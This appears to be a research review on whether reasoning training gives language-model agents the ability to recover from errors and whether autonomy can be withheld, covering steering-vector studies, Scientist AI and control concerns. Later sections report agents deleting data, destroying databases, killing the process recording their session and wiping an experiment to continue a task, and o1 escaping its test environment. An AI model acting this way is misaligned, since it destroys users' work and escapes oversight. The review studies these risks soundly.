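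On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time without rewinding and 87.8% with it. Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had got stuck and continued each from the same point with and without rewinding, which is close to the ideal test for harnesses. The agent recovered in 8% of cases without rewinding and 30% with it.

These gains are much larger than those from training, but the researchers built the 82 tasks themselves, and many involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which others built, rewinding raised success from 78.7% to 83.1%. The harness can't undo anything outside the working files, such as a network request. It also relies on a checker that rejects incomplete work and identifies the first unmet requirement, so the agent doesn't have to detect its failure alone.

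When the software restored the agent's context but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate with no rewinding. The context then described an earlier version of the files. When the software restored everything but discarded the note, success was 51.2%, presumably because the agent often repeated the same mistake.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, found a similar dependence in ScienceWorld, a text-based world of simulated science experiments. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 67.9% of the time as an ordinary agent, 70.5% when it kept lessons but couldn't undo anything, and 69.4% when it could return to earlier states but kept no lessons. When it could do both, it succeeded 76.8% of the time. Their system requests a review when the agent asks for one and also at intervals of its own. Reviewing only at the agent's request lowered success to 73.4%,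 which suggests the agent did not always ask for a review when it needed one. The same model played every role, so the improvement did not come from a stronger reviewer.

### A message or a map

The most dramatic numbers come from DERAIL-550, a test that Mazaheri (2026), in *REPOT*, built from puzzles such as Tower of Hanoi and Blocksworld. The software follows a correct plan for about a third of its length, makes one wrong move, and hands the puzzle over. Two models with reasoning switched on had these success rates over 550 errors:

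| What the model gets | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| Error message only | 20.7% | 3.1% |
| Current state of the puzzle | 83.1% | 40.4% |
| Checkpoint, continuing from the last valid state | 80.7% | 59.6% |
| Checkpoint information, restarting from the beginning | 82.4% | 94.5% |

An error message alone barely helped GPT-5.4 mini, but the same model could solve almost every puzzle when it restarted with the checkpoint information. These models could plan a way to the goal but lacked a reliable account of where the pieces were. However, one rollback method did badly, at 13.1% and 4.5%, so the paper's summary overstates how consistently checkpoints help.

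Restarting worked best for GPT-5.4 mini by a wide margin, so this test measures puzzle-solving as well as recovery. In a separate comparison on puzzles the models had planned themselves, Mazaheri let GPT-5.4 mini either repair its failed plan from a checkpoint or write a new one. Overall success was 96.9% with repair and 96.6% with a new plan. An agent can't start over in this way once it has taken an action it can't undo, such as sending an email or spending money.

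### Missing or only unused

Such large gains don't prove that reasoning training left recovery out, because a harness can help in several ways, not all of which point to a gap in training. Rewinding lets an agent undo actions, which no training could put into its weights. An agent that can undo its mistakes may score higher without getting better at noticing them. The jump from 8% to 30% is therefore weak evidence about what GPT-5.4 had or hadn't learned, except that it could use rewinding sensibly once it was available.

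In real work, an agent can often find out the current state itself by listing the files or reloading the page. DERAIL-550 shows how much knowing the current state of a puzzle helps models, but not whether they would have checked it themselves. If an agent can check the state but doesn't, its skill at planning repairs goes unused because it lacks a separate skill, knowing when to check. The model that learned to run a search command before trying again had acquired this second skill.

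The best evidence that an agent has a skill it isn't using is improvement after a reminder to review the run, because the reminder adds no new abilities or information. In ScienceWorld, scheduled reviews raised success by about 3 points over reviews the agent requested, although the reviewer also got a summary of repeated and ineffective actions. Prompts to look again helped far more in Tsui's mathematics experiments than in Kraishan's tests with tools, so the unused skill may mostly be checking one's own steps.

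Zhu and colleagues have evidence that the distinction depends partly on whether one looks at single actions or whole runs. On a set of command-line tasks, the trained model's individual actions were fairly likely under the original model. By their measure, a typical one was perhaps a seventh as likely as one of the original model's own actions. Over a whole successful run, however, the trained model's responses were vastly less likely under the original model than under the trained one. A model may be able to produce each step of a recovery but almost never the complete sequence, which makes it hard to say whether it has the skill.

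The experiment would be more informative if it measured how much agent practice each copy needs. The researchers could train the untrained copy and the mathematics copy on agent tasks and record when each reaches, say, a 50% repair rate on the planted errors. If the mathematics copy needs only a tenth as much practice, reasoning training supplied most of the skill and agent training only brought it out. If both need the same amount, the mathematics training didn't help recovery. Zhang and colleagues used only 630 training examples, which seems very few to teach recovery from scratch, but Qwen3-8B had already had so much other training that its quick progress doesn't show which part helped.

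## Looking for a common mechanism inside the model

Two skills can look alike but depend on different internal processes. To test whether backtracking and self-checking in reasoning share a mechanism with error recovery in agents, researchers have to read and change a model's internal state while it works. This requires access to the model's weights, so the results below come from open models, most of them small.

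### Activations, probes and steering vectors

As a model reads and writes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each layer adjusts the list it receives, and the model uses the last layer's list to choose the next token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers, so we can treat the list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

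A linear probe computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the model's activations h plus a constant b. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant to labelled examples, such as activations recorded after right and wrong answers. If the result also separates right from wrong answers in new examples, the activations contain information about correctness, but the model doesn't necessarily use it.

Steering tests whether changing the activations changes the behaviour. Researchers choose a direction v and add a multiple of it while the model is writing, so that h becomes h + αv. A positive α amplifies whatever the direction represents, and a negative α suppresses it. A common way to find v is the difference of means:

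v = mean of h over D₊ − mean of h over D

Here D is a set of positions in the text, and D₊ is the subset linked to the behaviour. Suppose each list had only two numbers, averaging (3, 5) over D₊ and (1, 5) over D. Then v = (2, 0), because only the first number's average differs between D₊ and D. Steering with α = 2 would turn (1, 4) into (5, 4).

A successful steering experiment shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on that direction, because researchers often push the activations beyond their normal range.

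### A backtracking direction that predates reasoning

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) showed that adding a steering vector for backtracking makes reasoning models backtrack more, and subtracting it makes them backtrack less. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), Ward, Lin and colleagues investigated where such a vector comes from by studying DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training the base model Llama-3.1-8B to imitate R1's reasoning.

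Ward and colleagues ran the reasoning model on 300 prompts and had GPT-4o mark the sentences in which the reasoning model backtracked. They then computed difference-of-means vectors from the reasoning model's activations. A vector computed only from activations at the word "Wait" might have captured little more than the writing of that word, so they also tried earlier positions. The vector worked best when the activations came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, usually around the start of the previous sentence. Layer 10 gave the strongest effect.

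Next they ran the same text through the base model, which had not written it, and computed a second vector from the base model's activations. They added each vector to each model:

| Source of the vector | Added to the base model | Added to the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | More backtracking |
| Reasoning model | No backtracking | More backtracking |

The base model's vector worked about as well in the reasoning model as the reasoning model's own. The two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. (This measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for identical directions to 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in so large a space would score close to 0.)

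The base model already represents something that tends to precede a backtrack, but it doesn't respond by backtracking. Training appears to have connected this existing signal to a new response, which is what Ward and colleagues mean by "repurposed". This finding is compatible with the evidence that some base models backtrack occasionally, because the experiment concerns one trigger in one model.

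The relevance to agents depends on what the signal represents. If it is something as general as "this approach isn't working", training might connect it to reverting a bad edit as easily as to writing "wait". If it is a feature of text that reads like someone solving a puzzle aloud, there is less reason to expect that. The model also learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so the result is only indirect evidence about reasoning training.

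### Error, uncertainty or a habit of writing "wait"

Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", so the direction could simply be promoting a word. To test this, they checked which output words the vector directly favours. The base model's vector did not favour "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at steering. The direction therefore seems to act earlier in the process than the choice of word.

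The word count is still a rough measure. Ward and colleagues read the sentences it picked out and found that about 83% were real backtracks. Its precision against GPT-4o's labels fell from 63% without steering to 48% at the highest steering strength, so some of the added "waits" probably changed nothing. The researchers also didn't measure whether the extra backtracks corrected any errors.

The direction was a poor probe for backtracking. It was active through much of the text, even where the model didn't backtrack, and was sometimes absent when it did. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several triggers. Adding random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, though the effect was smaller than with the direction, so any steering experiment on backtracking needs a control with meaningless directions.

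Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, have better evidence that uncertainty contributes to backtracking. They asked three 32-billion-parameter models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9 whenever they proposed an answer in their chain of thought. They used the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence activations as a confidence direction. Adding this direction right after a proposed answer lowered the probability that the next word was "Wait", "But" or similar by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points.

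They also computed a commitment direction from the difference between a model's final proposal and its earlier ones. This direction controlled backtracking about equally well but barely changed the confidence that the models reported. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, so at least two separate internal directions can affect a model's tendency to backtrack.

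A more confident model isn't necessarily more accurate. Most of the backtracking in these models was repetition, since they proposed only one distinct answer in 84–89% of chains. But when Cheng and colleagues raised confidence from the start of the chain, Olmo 3's accuracy on the AIME 2026 competition fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, compared with 79.2% when they waited for 5,000 tokens first. The differences are small and come from few problems, but they suggest that some of the early doubts were useful.

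Nobody has compared Ward and colleagues' direction with the confidence direction in the same model. Given the evidence so far, a habit of writing "wait" is unlikely to fully explain their direction, but we don't know whether it represents doubt, a real error or something else that comes before a change of approach.

### Signals of a wrong answer

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer in a chain of thought was right. A probe's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On mathematics, most scores were about 0.8 or higher, and the best exceeded 0.9. Scores were lower on logic puzzles. For one model, a probe trained on a standard set of mathematics problems scored 0.84 on similar problems but 0.63 on logic puzzles,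 and even a probe trained on logic puzzles scored only 0.67 on them.

The probes also worked before the model had written the answer. A tenth of the way through the text leading up to an answer, their accuracy was 14 points below its peak of 79%. When Zhang and colleagues stopped a model as soon as the probe rated an answer as likely to be correct, the model used up to 24% fewer tokens without losing accuracy. The model was therefore not making good use of the information about correctness in its activations, much as agents fail to use visible evidence.

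Some of the signal Zhang and colleagues found may reflect how hard a problem is rather than whether an answer is wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. Suppose a model solves one problem in nine attempts out of ten and another in one out of ten. A predictor that only identifies the problem will score 0.90 over all 20 attempts, although it can't distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem. The paper reports that Bulut (2026) found this in reasoning models, where a strong probe's score fell to nearly chance when the comparison was limited to attempts at the same problem.

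### A checking circuit in a small model

Researchers use circuit studies to look for the parts of a network that perform a computation, whereas probes show what information is present. For *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with reinforcement learning. The model wrote out one attempt after another and marked each with either "this works" or "not" followed by the target number, so the researchers knew exactly where it made each check.

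They focused on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the current position. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 directed at least a tenth of their attention to the target number when the model reached a correct answer. Turning off three of these heads stopped the check almost every time. The model would then reach the target, label the attempt a failure and keep searching indefinitely.

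Turning off the 33 heads also disrupted checking in the base model, but turning off the three had a weaker effect there. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. In the larger DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, they had to turn off 351 heads to disrupt checking. Even then, the model usually rejected the correct answer at first, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it, so it evidently has other ways to check.

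This circuit compares a result with a number in the prompt. An agent could use something similar to check that a file has the required name, but not to recognise that a search result is out of date, because the prompt doesn't contain the right answer. *The Validation Gap* (2025) describes an even shallower check in four small models. To detect arithmetic errors, these models relied on attention heads that check whether the numbers written in a solution match. These heads are in the middle layers and act before the later layers have finished the calculation. A model can therefore approve a wrong result even when it is able to calculate the right one.

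### New skills, or better timing

If reasoning training mainly strengthens checks that already exist, it might be teaching a model when to use them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by building hybrids of a base model and a reasoning model. If both models would write the same next token after reading the same text, the hybrid writes it. Otherwise, the reasoning model's activations select one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as verifying a result. A steering vector then pushes the base model toward that kind of step, and the base model writes the token.

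The score is the share of the gap between the two models that the hybrid closes. On school mathematics, for example, the base model Qwen2.5-32B got 69.5% right, its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning got 97.2%, and the hybrid got 95.5%, so it closed about 94% of the gap. The hybrids closed roughly 76% of the gap across four pairs trained by reinforcement learning alone and three sets of problems, and about 11% across five pairs whose training included imitating worked examples of reasoning. When the researchers replaced the vectors with random ones in two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, the hybrids did worse than the base models.

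Reinforcement learning seems mostly to teach timing, while imitation seems to add or change the skills themselves, but Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may instead be worse at finding the right vectors for models trained by imitation. One of the pairs with an imitation-trained model was the Llama pair that Ward and colleagues studied, and its hybrid closed almost none of the gap. That agrees with the finding that neither backtracking vector made the base Llama backtrack, apparently because the base model had the signal but lacked the response to it.

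If reasoning training mostly teaches a model when to backtrack, transfer to agents depends on which cues the model has learned to respond to. A base model may well be able to restore a file when prompted. Training on mathematics may then teach it to stop when an equation looks wrong, but not when a command prints nothing. The experiments all used mathematics, so they don't show how general the learned timing is.

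### Internal signs of an agent's mistakes

Studies of agents' internal workings have mostly looked at mistakes in tool calls. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained small classifiers to flag a faulty call before the software runs it. The classifiers read the last layer's activations at the function's name, its arguments and the end of the call. They were right 86% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B, 74% for a Qwen model and 73% for Llama-3.1-8B. Asking the model several times and comparing the calls was more accurate, at 94–95%, but required extra runs. The tools were simple, such as loan and calorie calculators. Flagging a call before it runs also prevents an error rather than showing that the agent can recover from one.

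Whether an entire run will fail is harder to predict from activations. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used ten attempts at each of 500 software tasks by each of two models, and trained probes on activations from after the first, third, fifth and tenth turns. When they compared attempts at the same task, the probes' average scores were 0.509 and 0.513, barely above guessing. The result doesn't rule out an internal sign of an error, since many runs may not have gone wrong by the tenth turn, and an agent can make a mistake early and still succeed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) addresses a narrower question by training probes to pick out the step that caused a failure. But those probes use the activations of a model reading the finished transcript, which may differ from those of the agent that made the mistake.

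### When an internal correction is a repair

*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, September 2026) is the most careful attempt so far to correct agents' decisions by changing the model's activations. The model has four options: call a tool, ask the user for missing information, answer directly, or decline. Li and Li identify a common type of error, such as calling a tool when the model should have declined, and compute a steering direction to correct it. A probe then reads the model's activations on each new request. If it detects signs of that error, the software reruns the request with the steering direction added to the activations.

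The experiments covered seven models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters. On Phi-3.5-mini, the probe fired on 200 errors and 93 decisions that were already right. Steering corrected 107 of the errors, turned 46 into different errors and left 47 unchanged. It also made 52 of the 93 correct decisions wrong. The net gain was therefore 55 correct decisions (107 minus 52), a figure that the 46 new errors don't affect.

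Li and Li therefore call a correction a repair only if it usually leads to the right action, does not spoil decisions that were already right, and does both by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. For three of the models, they fixed the criteria and settings before opening the test data. Only Qwen3-8B passed. Steering changed 52 of its 87 errors, 38 of them to the right action, and spoiled none of its 211 correct decisions. But the probe fired on only six of those 211, so steering was rarely applied to correct decisions and we still know little about its effect on them.

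For each of these three models, they compared the chosen direction with 59 random directions of the same strength. On Qwen3-8B, the chosen direction corrected 38 errors, while the best random direction corrected 8. On two of the other four models, some random directions did at least as well as the chosen one. The chosen direction had a net gain of 12 decisions on Mistral-7B, but random directions averaged 29. On Llama-3.1-8B, 5 of 20 random directions matched or beat the chosen one.

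This repair is more limited than recovery in an agent run. The model decides before it has called any tool, so no fault has occurred and there is nothing to undo. Li and Li also computed their directions from decisions about tools, so the study doesn't show whether a direction computed from mathematics would have an effect.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies has tested one direction or circuit both in mathematics and in an agent recovering from an error, and no other published study appears to have done so. The methods already exist, however. Qwen3-32B would be a reasonable model to start with, because Cheng and colleagues could steer its backtracking, and Tsui found that with its chain of thought on it recovers from most errors planted in its own text. The experiment could go as follows:

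1. Compute the backtracking direction from mathematics alone, using activations from shortly before the model abandons a step that really was wrong. Choose the layer and strength on separate problems with planted errors. Subtracting the direction should reduce recovery there while leaving accuracy on ordinary problems roughly intact. Then fix these settings.
2. As in the proposed test of the training claim, start from saved agent runs with injected faults, each paired with a fault-free copy. Include bad edits, tools that return an error and tools that return a plausible but wrong value.
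3. Continue every run from the same point with the direction subtracted, with it added, and with no steering. Repeat with random directions of the same length.
4. Score detection and repair as in that test, without letting the scorers know which runs were steered. Score a change of plan by whether the next action suits the fault, since repeating a call is often the right response to a timeout.

The mechanistic claim would have strong support if subtracting the direction reduced all three scores far more than subtracting random directions did, while the agent still finished its fault-free tasks. If the agent instead missed more wrong values but responded to error messages as before, this would suggest that mathematics and agent work share a process for doubting a result, while reading an error message relies on something else. Alternatively, detection might fall while repair stayed the same,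 as one might expect in software engineering, where Rahman and colleagues found that agents often fix mistakes without mentioning them.

Tests that add the direction need a stricter standard, because an agent that doubts everything will catch more faults. Suppose adding the direction made the agent report a problem in 80% of faulty runs, up from 60%, but also in 45% of the fault-free copies, up from 25%. The agent would be reporting more problems without being any better at telling whether a run has one.

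If subtracting the direction didn't affect recovery, that result would be hard to interpret on its own. Recovery might use a different process, the model might have other triggers for the same process, or a direction computed from mathematics might have no effect in an agent's very different context. Counting backtracks in the agent's chain of thought would help. If they became rarer and the agent still reverted its bad edits, that would be good evidence that visible backtracking isn't what drives its recovery. If backtracks didn't become rarer, the steering had failed, and the experiment would provide little evidence about recovery.

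The main obstacle is the amount of compute required. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the repair rate from 45% to 35% would require about 370 independent runs per condition. Testing the real direction and 59 random ones would then take about 22,000 runs, plus the fault-free copies. But each run could stop soon after the fault, and comparing continuations from the same saved point should reduce the number of runs needed.

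## Judging whether reasoning can advance while autonomy is withheld

Some researchers want to build AI systems that reason well and do useful science but do not carry out long tasks on their own. Much of what people want from AI, such as new drugs or better forecasts, depends on good answers, while many of the accidents they fear require a system that keeps acting. If the skills that improve answers also help a system recover from its mistakes, it will be harder to improve reasoning without also making the system better at working autonomously.

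### Scientist AI and bounded services

The most developed version of this proposal is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025). They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). They claim that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the ways they describe, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control of it. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it would have almost no affordances because it could only output probabilities.

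For example, a researcher might ask whether a new drug will lower blood pressure. One part of the system would propose theories that explain the existing data, and another would weigh the theories and return a probability, say 70%. The system would keep no memory between questions. The group hopes scientists will use it to speed up research and developers will use it to block an agent's harmful actions.

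Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned this idea into a formal safety case. Their training data would separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training would also never reward the system for what happens after someone uses its predictions, a rule they call consequence invariance. Under these and other conditions, they prove that

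probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some predictors over others, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The theorem doesn't give values for R or C, but Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards harm.

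Scientist AI would not get the usual reasoning training, because Bengio wants to avoid reinforcement learning altogether. It would still check its reasoning. One component would propose intermediate statements, much like a chain of thought, and the predictor would estimate how likely each is to be true. It would learn to do this by explaining a fixed set of data. Experiments on ordinary reasoning training are therefore only indirectly relevant to Scientist AI, but they apply directly to a cheaper plan, in which a developer continues ordinary reasoning training, leaves out practice on agent tasks, and expects the model to remain bad at long runs.

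Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed a looser division, in which advanced AI takes the form of many services instead of a single agent. A definition on the forum LessWrong describes such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. One service might design a circuit and another might test it. In a talk at the conference EA Global (2018), Drexler described agents as useful products but not central to this approach. The approach doesn't need a new training method, because it limits each service's task, resources and time.

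### Why tools tend to become agents

The best-known objection comes from the writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern quotes Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of tools, who described a tool as software that calculates the best action and displays it, whereas an agent executes it. On this definition, a programmer can turn a tool into an agent by changing the last step.

Gwern gives two reasons to expect people to give AIs autonomy, one of which is economic. If human review takes half the time needed for a decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the whole process. Removing the reviewer removes this limit, and the user gains more from this as the AI improves.

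Gwern's other reason is that agents should also be better at answering questions. They can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run, and how long to work on a problem. Gwern includes choices made inside a single computation, such as which parts of the input to concentrate on. Backtracking is a choice of this kind, since the model decides what to think about next. Gwern adds that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can decline to act whenever acting doesn't help. (This assumes that it has had enough data to learn when to decline.)

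One can accept most of this and still defend the proposal. A model that decides to recheck a multiplication is making a choice, but it changes only its own text. A developer could allow such choices and give the model no tools. This defence is weaker if the training claim is right and a model that learns to control its thoughts also learns to control its actions. Gwern's argument makes that claim more plausible but doesn't show how much of the skill carries over to actions.

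In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Bengio said that a good predictor can also estimate how much an experiment would reduce its uncertainty. Scientists could use these estimates to choose experiments, then run them themselves. But according to *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), a post by the British research funding agency ARIA, researchers are already connecting AI systems to autonomous laboratories that design experiments, run them, process the results and start again. A developer who sells only the reasoning would be competing with developers whose systems also run the experiments.

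### How a predictor becomes an agent

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do, carrying out its answers and feeding back the results. They proposed using another copy of the predictor to block dangerous requests, and added that technical measures would not be enough without laws and treaties.

Suppose a harness used the predictor to fix the program that misreads dates. After a bad edit, three tests fail. The harness lists some possible next actions, and the predictor estimates how likely each is to lead to a working program. It might give 60% for restoring the file, 20% for editing the code again and 5% for running the same tests again, so the harness restores the file.

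To recover, the predictor only has to forecast well from the current state of the files, without generating a thought like "wait, that was wrong". Recovery would be harder if the bad edit had produced no error message, because the predictor would then have to account for a possible silent failure. A well-calibrated predictor should be able to estimate the chance of that too, if the harness prompts it to. So building an excellent predictor also builds much of what an agent needs for recovery, even if the predictor was never trained on agent tasks.

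Bengio's own plans now include an agent. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that the world is demanding agents, and described an agentic Scientist AI as the next step after using the predictor as a guardrail. It could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened. The same network would choose actions and estimate their harm, and training would keep it from favouring actions whose harm it can't estimate reliably. Bengio expects this agent to have guarantees like the predictor's. If it does, advocates of Scientist AI won't need to withhold autonomy, only to prevent the agent from having goals that nobody chose.

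It has yet to be shown that reasoning can advance while autonomy is withheld. The 2026 safety case does not cover agents that people build on top of the predictor, deliberate misuse, or honest mistakes. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, describes agentic extensions as current research. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale, so the full system was still some way from completion. Wiblin (2026), who conducted the interview, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory and worry that it will arrive too late to matter.

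Others have given the predictor a supporting role from the start. *AI Safety* (2026) places it inside a larger system that acts autonomously, though the predictor itself has no autonomy. For example, another component might propose installing a software patch, and the predictor would forecast the consequences.

### What a developer can withhold

"Withholding autonomy" can mean withholding the ability to sustain a long run, the disposition to pursue goals, or the opportunity to act. These roughly match intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances in the 2025 paper, but intelligence covers much more than the ability to sustain a long run.

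Opportunity includes tools, permissions and the length of a run. Developers can control these fairly well if they keep the model on their own servers, though users can still run the model's text as commands on their own computers. Developers lose this control if they release the weights.

Limits on run length are also weaker than they look. Suppose an agent makes an error on 2% of its steps and repairs a tenth of those errors, so 1.8% of its steps ruin the job. It would finish a 200-step job only 2.6% of the time. If the developer limits each run to 20 steps and a user splits the job into ten parts, the agent would finish each part about 70% of the time. If the user's software can tell whether a part has succeeded, and can restore the files when it hasn't, the whole job would take about 14 runs on average. The limit would hardly slow the user down, even though the agent is no more capable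 than before.

This is also the main weakness of bounded services as a way to withhold autonomy. The services remain tools if a person checks each result before the next service starts, but they become parts of an agent if software does the checking. Many jobs don't divide neatly into separate services, and reliable automatic checks are often the hardest part to build. But where tests already exist, as in programming, checking takes almost no extra work.

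Scientist AI mainly tries to withhold the disposition to pursue goals. Its training should keep the predictor from developing goals of its own, but a user can still supply one in the question. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about ordinary language models, which a harness can direct toward goals even if their training gave them none. Withholding the disposition therefore protects against a system that pursues goals nobody gave it, but does little to stop a person who wants to turn the system into an agent.

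Conversely, training for ability may produce some of the disposition. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It), an online companion to a book on AI risk, AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. One incident doesn't establish a trend, but it shows a reasoning model working around an obstacle in a way its developers had not intended.

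The shared-skill argument matters most for the ability to sustain a long run. Unlike a withheld permission, a missing ability would stay missing if someone stole the weights or wrote a new harness, at least until they trained the model further. Its absence would therefore be the most durable of the three safeguards. If reasoning training produces the ability anyway, developers lose that safeguard and have to rely on the other two.

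The Scientist AI proposal doesn't depend on withholding the ability to recover from errors, so its argument against hidden goals could still hold even if reasoning and error recovery turned out to be the same skill. But in that case, anyone who turned the system into an agent would get a more capable one.

### Three cases

The consequences for a developer depend on how much recovery comes with reasoning. As an illustration, take the agent above, which lasts 38 steps at 50% success. Better reasoning then halves its error rate from 2% to 1%. The next table applies the detection-and-repair formula, with invented repair rates:

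| Relation between the skills | Errors repaired after reasoning improves | Steps at 50% success | Steps if someone raises repair to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 55% | 154 | 154 |
| Partly shared | 30% | 99 | 154 |
| Separate | 10% | 77 | 154 |

If error recovery in agents depends entirely on the same mechanisms as reasoning, the developer can't withhold it without also withholding some reasoning ability. Leaving out agent training would make little difference, because the model would already have learned error recovery through its mathematics training. Suppressing error recovery afterwards would damage the model's ability to check its own answers. The developer can still withhold tools and permissions, but a user with the weights could restore both with an ordinary harness and no fine-tuning.

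If reasoning and agentic work share only some error-recovery skills, the developer can train the model without the ones that reasoning doesn't teach. Without practice with tools, the model might notice errors in its own text but not suspect a problem when a command prints nothing. The released model would seem much worse at long tasks than at mathematics.

Closing this gap could take little work. Rewinding and brief training on failed tool calls both helped existing models, though it could take more work for a model whose developer had deliberately left out agent tasks.

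Better reasoning could also reduce the practice needed to close the gap. If training on mathematics prepares a model to learn from agent practice, as Pang and colleagues' results hint, a new reasoning model could appear no better at recovery than the last one yet need far less practice to learn it. The developer would see no sign of this in the released model's results.

If error recovery is a separate skill from backtracking and self-checking in reasoning, leaving out agent training withholds it. To add it themselves, outsiders would need suitable tasks, a way to score them and enough compute for long runs. Some of this is already available. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, their model for finding mistakes, on 1,904 labelled runs, and they are releasing the data and the method. Anyone could train a similar checker and use it to choose among an agent's attempts.

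Even complete separation wouldn't be enough by itself to make the proposal work. In the last row of the table, the agent still repairs only a tenth of its errors, but its runs double from 38 steps to 77 because it makes fewer of them. At the old error rate, it would have had to repair 55% of its errors to get the same increase. A developer who withheld every improvement in recovery would therefore still have released an agent that runs for twice as many steps.

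In the table, run length is 154 steps with full sharing, twice the 77 steps with full separation. If run length in steps corresponds roughly to time horizon, withholding recovery in this example would delay longer runs by one doubling time, or about 3.6 months at the current pace.

Withholding recovery is worth more if recovery can become very good. With a 1% error rate and 90% of errors repaired, the agent would last 693 steps, nine times as long as the agent with separate skills. A gap that large would give a developer a much better reason to leave out agent training, but it would also give others more to gain by adding recovery back.

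### Recovery can prevent harm or cause it

Withholding error recovery could also make agents more dangerous. People will put imperfect models into harnesses anyway, and an agent that can't detect its own errors may do damage and keep going.

Rahman and colleagues checked the runs in their study for unsafe actions, including the runs that had solved their tasks. They used a language model to judge each suspicious action in the context of the whole run, and found 65 unsafe actions, about one for every 39 runs. None of them was necessary for the task. In 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk, and 75% of the actions were irreversible. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13).

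Some of this happened in runs scored as solved. Agents took an irreversible, destructive action in 3 of those runs according to one judge model, and in 14 according to another. In one run, the agent killed the process that was recording its session. The total is therefore uncertain, although the two judges agreed more closely on what the unsafe actions were like. The rate may also be quite different for current agents in real use, because these were benchmark tasks and most of the models date from 2025.

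Better recovery could have repaired the damage from only about 16 of the 65 actions. The other 49 or so could not be undone, so the agent would have had to prevent them by asking before a deletion whether another copy existed. Even after an irreversible action, an agent that notices what it has done can stop and tell someone.

But some of the harm came from attempts at recovery. One agent was building a project when it got the message "No space left on device". It cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and went on to finish the task. The agent had detected a problem, worked out the cause and removed the obstacle, so a study that counts removed obstacles could score this as a successful recovery. Rahman and colleagues found that many of the unsafe actions happened late in long runs, when agents cleared files or freed resources to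 continue.

An agent that was worse at recovery might have given up when the disk filled, and the experiment would have survived. Recovery makes an agent more persistent, and whether this is safe depends on what the agent checks before it removes an obstacle. Developers might therefore do better to train agents to recover carefully than to leave recovery out. For instance, they could train agents to prefer repairs they can undo and to ask permission before deleting anything. Such training would make agents safer to use, but developers would no longer be withholding the ability to recover.

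The usual measures would miss many of these actions. In the study, 54% of the unsafe actions were labeled as correct steps, since an action can be harmful without setting back the agent's progress on the task. An agent could therefore score better on both recovery and task success while doing more damage.

### What to measure before relying on the separation

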